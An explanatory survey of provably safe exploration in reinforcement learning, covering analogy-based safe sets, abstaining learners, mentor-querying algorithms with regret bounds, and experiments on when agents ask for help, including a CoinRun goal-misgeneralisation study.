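A learner can avoid traps if it knows some safe actions and can use them to learn about other actions. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) compares this to a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground.

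In the Safe-PAC-MDP setting, dangerous actions have negative rewards. The learner is given these rewards in advance, but not which harmless-looking actions lead to states where every action is dangerous, as when a walker loses its balance. An algorithm is Safe-PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1−δ, it never takes a dangerous action in an endless run and is more than ε worse than the best safe policy on only polynomially many steps. The probability applies to the whole run because a fixed risk at each step, however small, would make an accident almost certain eventually.

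The ASE algorithm starts with a set of safe state–action pairs that the learner can move around in without leaving. It also has a list of analogies, which describe how similar the outcomes of two pairs are. ASE makes an optimistic plan, as MBIE does, and follows it if the plan stays within the safe set. Otherwise, it tries safe pairs that resemble the ones it needs. It adds a new pair to the set only when it has identified every state the pair can lead to and has a safe route back from each one.

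To rule out a possible next state, the learner must also know a minimum size τ for all non-zero transition probabilities. With six states, τ = 0.05 and 95% confidence in one estimate, ASE must try an exact analogue about 23,000 times before it can consider adding a state-action pair to its safe set. The "best safe policy" must always have a safe route back to the starting set, so the guarantee leaves out any reward in a state with no safe way back, even if going there is harmless.

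Roderick and colleagues tested ASE on a grid of islands surrounded by dangerous states and compared it with ordinary learners given the same analogies. On average, MBIE reached 85 unsafe states, an ε-greedy learner 915 and R-MAX 5,016, while ASE reached none.

Letting the learner safely do nothing can also help. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a learner that sees a new input at each step and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy. That policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. It works well on one familiar input, and its reward changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. If inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, a cautious learner that first tries the policy near the familiar input has sublinear regret.

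Caution does not help if every input is unfamiliar. Suppose that L = 1 and that all inputs in a 1,000-step run are at a distance of 1,000 from the familiar one. If the policy would earn 1 every time, never using it gives a regret of 1,000. If it would earn −999 every time, even a single use adds 999 to the regret. The learner can't tell which case it is in without trying the policy, so its expected regret is about 500 or more in at least one of them. Liaw and Plaut's model also has no states, so an action can lose a lot of reward but can't change what happens next.

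Other methods start with a policy that is already safe. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) proves sublinear regret for a learner that satisfies a safety constraint, but that regret is still a sum over episodes.

### Asking a mentor

An advisor can show the learner which actions are safe without the learner having to try the others. In Kosoy's setting, the learner at each step either acts or delegates to an advisor and watches what the advisor does. The advisor must never enter a trap and must choose a long-run optimal action with at least some small probability, but it can otherwise perform poorly. If no action is a trap, even an advisor that acts at random qualifies, so a learner that always delegates may have high regret.

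The learner starts with N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's habits. It chooses a plan by posterior sampling and discards hypotheses that become too unlikely. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis allows that the advisor might take it. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor takes only safe actions. Otherwise, the learner delegates to the advisor.

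With suitable settings, the learner's regret is of order (1−γ)^(−3/4), and the learner delegates on the order of (1−γ)^(−1/4) times. This regret compares the learner with the best policy from the start of the run, so falling into a trap counts in full. With γ = 0.9999, the learner can earn a total reward of at most 10,000, and the rates give a regret of 1,000 and 10 delegations. But both bounds also grow like N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, the regret bound is smaller than the maximum reward only when 1/(1−γ) exceeds about a trillion, ignoring constants and other factors.

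*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the list of hypotheses with a measure of similarity. It describes each situation by n numbers and assumes **local generalisation**, which means that if the mentor's action is safe in one situation, using it in another adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run minus the learner's.

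Similarity alone is not enough, because the learner's regret can provably approach 1, the worst possible value, if it asks on a shrinking share of steps. The proof divides the inputs from 0 to 1 into many small sections, each with its own right action. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and 1,000 questions, the learner has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. Each wrong guess adds a risk of only about 1 in 40,000 on average, but over the whole run the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would have been certain to avoid it.

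The learner therefore also has to know a limited class of policies that includes the mentor's. One suitable limit is a finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of two actions. If the inputs are also not too concentrated in a few places, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking the mentor both shrink to zero.

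The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to MDPs with infinitely many states, no restarts and possible traps. At each step the learner does the following:

1. Use Hedge to pick an action, based on what the mentor has shown so far.
2. If the current state is not close to any state where the learner asked because it was unfamiliar and the mentor took that action, ask the mentor and copy the answer.
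3. Otherwise, take the action. Now and then, ask the mentor anyway to improve Hedge's predictions.

A one-dimensional example shows how the bound arises. Over a million steps, with L = 1 and ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner asks roughly 32,000 questions at random times. This limits it to about 32 wrong actions in familiar states. A state is familiar if it is within 0.001 of an earlier example, so each wrong action there adds at most 0.001 to the risk of irreparable damage, and together they add about 0.032. Such damage can reduce the total reward by up to a million, so the regret is about 32,000, or 3.2% of the maximum.

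| Result | Setting | Regret | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy, 2019 | N hypotheses, finitely many states | (1−γ)^(−3/4) | (1−γ)^(−1/4) |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | avoiding catastrophe only | T^(−1/(2n+1)) | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | reward in an MDP without restarts | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

The exponents in the last row approach 1 quickly as the dimension n grows. With ten dimensions, the learner asks a question on about half the steps in a run of a million, and reducing that share to 1% would take about 10⁴⁴ steps. The number of questions grows this fast because the learner needs examples from all over an n-dimensional space.

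The two approaches also need different mentors. Kosoy's learner can outperform its advisor. The later papers allow any fixed mentor, but guarantee only that the learner does nearly as well as that mentor. The guarantee is therefore worthless if the mentor is reckless. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it has to measure the similarity between states perfectly.

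### Do agents ask at the right time?

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun, a Procgen platform game. They trained an agent with PPO on levels where the coin was always at the far right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall, a case of goal misgeneralisation. The mentor was a second agent trained on the test levels. Each experiment covered 1,000 levels. Because the levels restart, the experiments test when an agent asks for help but don't test whether it can learn without restarts.

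The agent did better when it asked whenever it was unsure of its next action, even if it asked rarely. But it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin. Using an anomaly detector to decide when to ask worked better, especially when the detector used the agent's internal representation of the screen instead of the raw image. Asking at random times worked about as well as using the detector and clearly better than asking when unsure, probably because the random questions came earlier in the level.

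To see how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies on the test levels to decide when to ask. Both did far better than every other method. The policy given the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The policy given only the first agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was in view (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%). It asked mostly near ledges, where the coin often was.

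Trinh and colleagues conclude that the first agent's representation did not include the coin. During training, running right was enough to reach it. This is a problem for the theory too, because the new levels would count as familiar under a similarity measure that ignores the coin.

A larger test had a similar result. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid worlds, Procgen games and robot tasks, and evaluated more than 2,600 policies. The agent could hand control to an expert and take it back, but had no access to the expert during training. To choose among policies before the test, they had the trained agent stand in for the expert and a deliberately undertrained copy stand in for the agent. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of policies trained with access to the expert and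 the test environment. Danesh and colleagues attribute the gap to the methods' simple rules for deciding when to ask the expert, rather than to the way policies were chosen.
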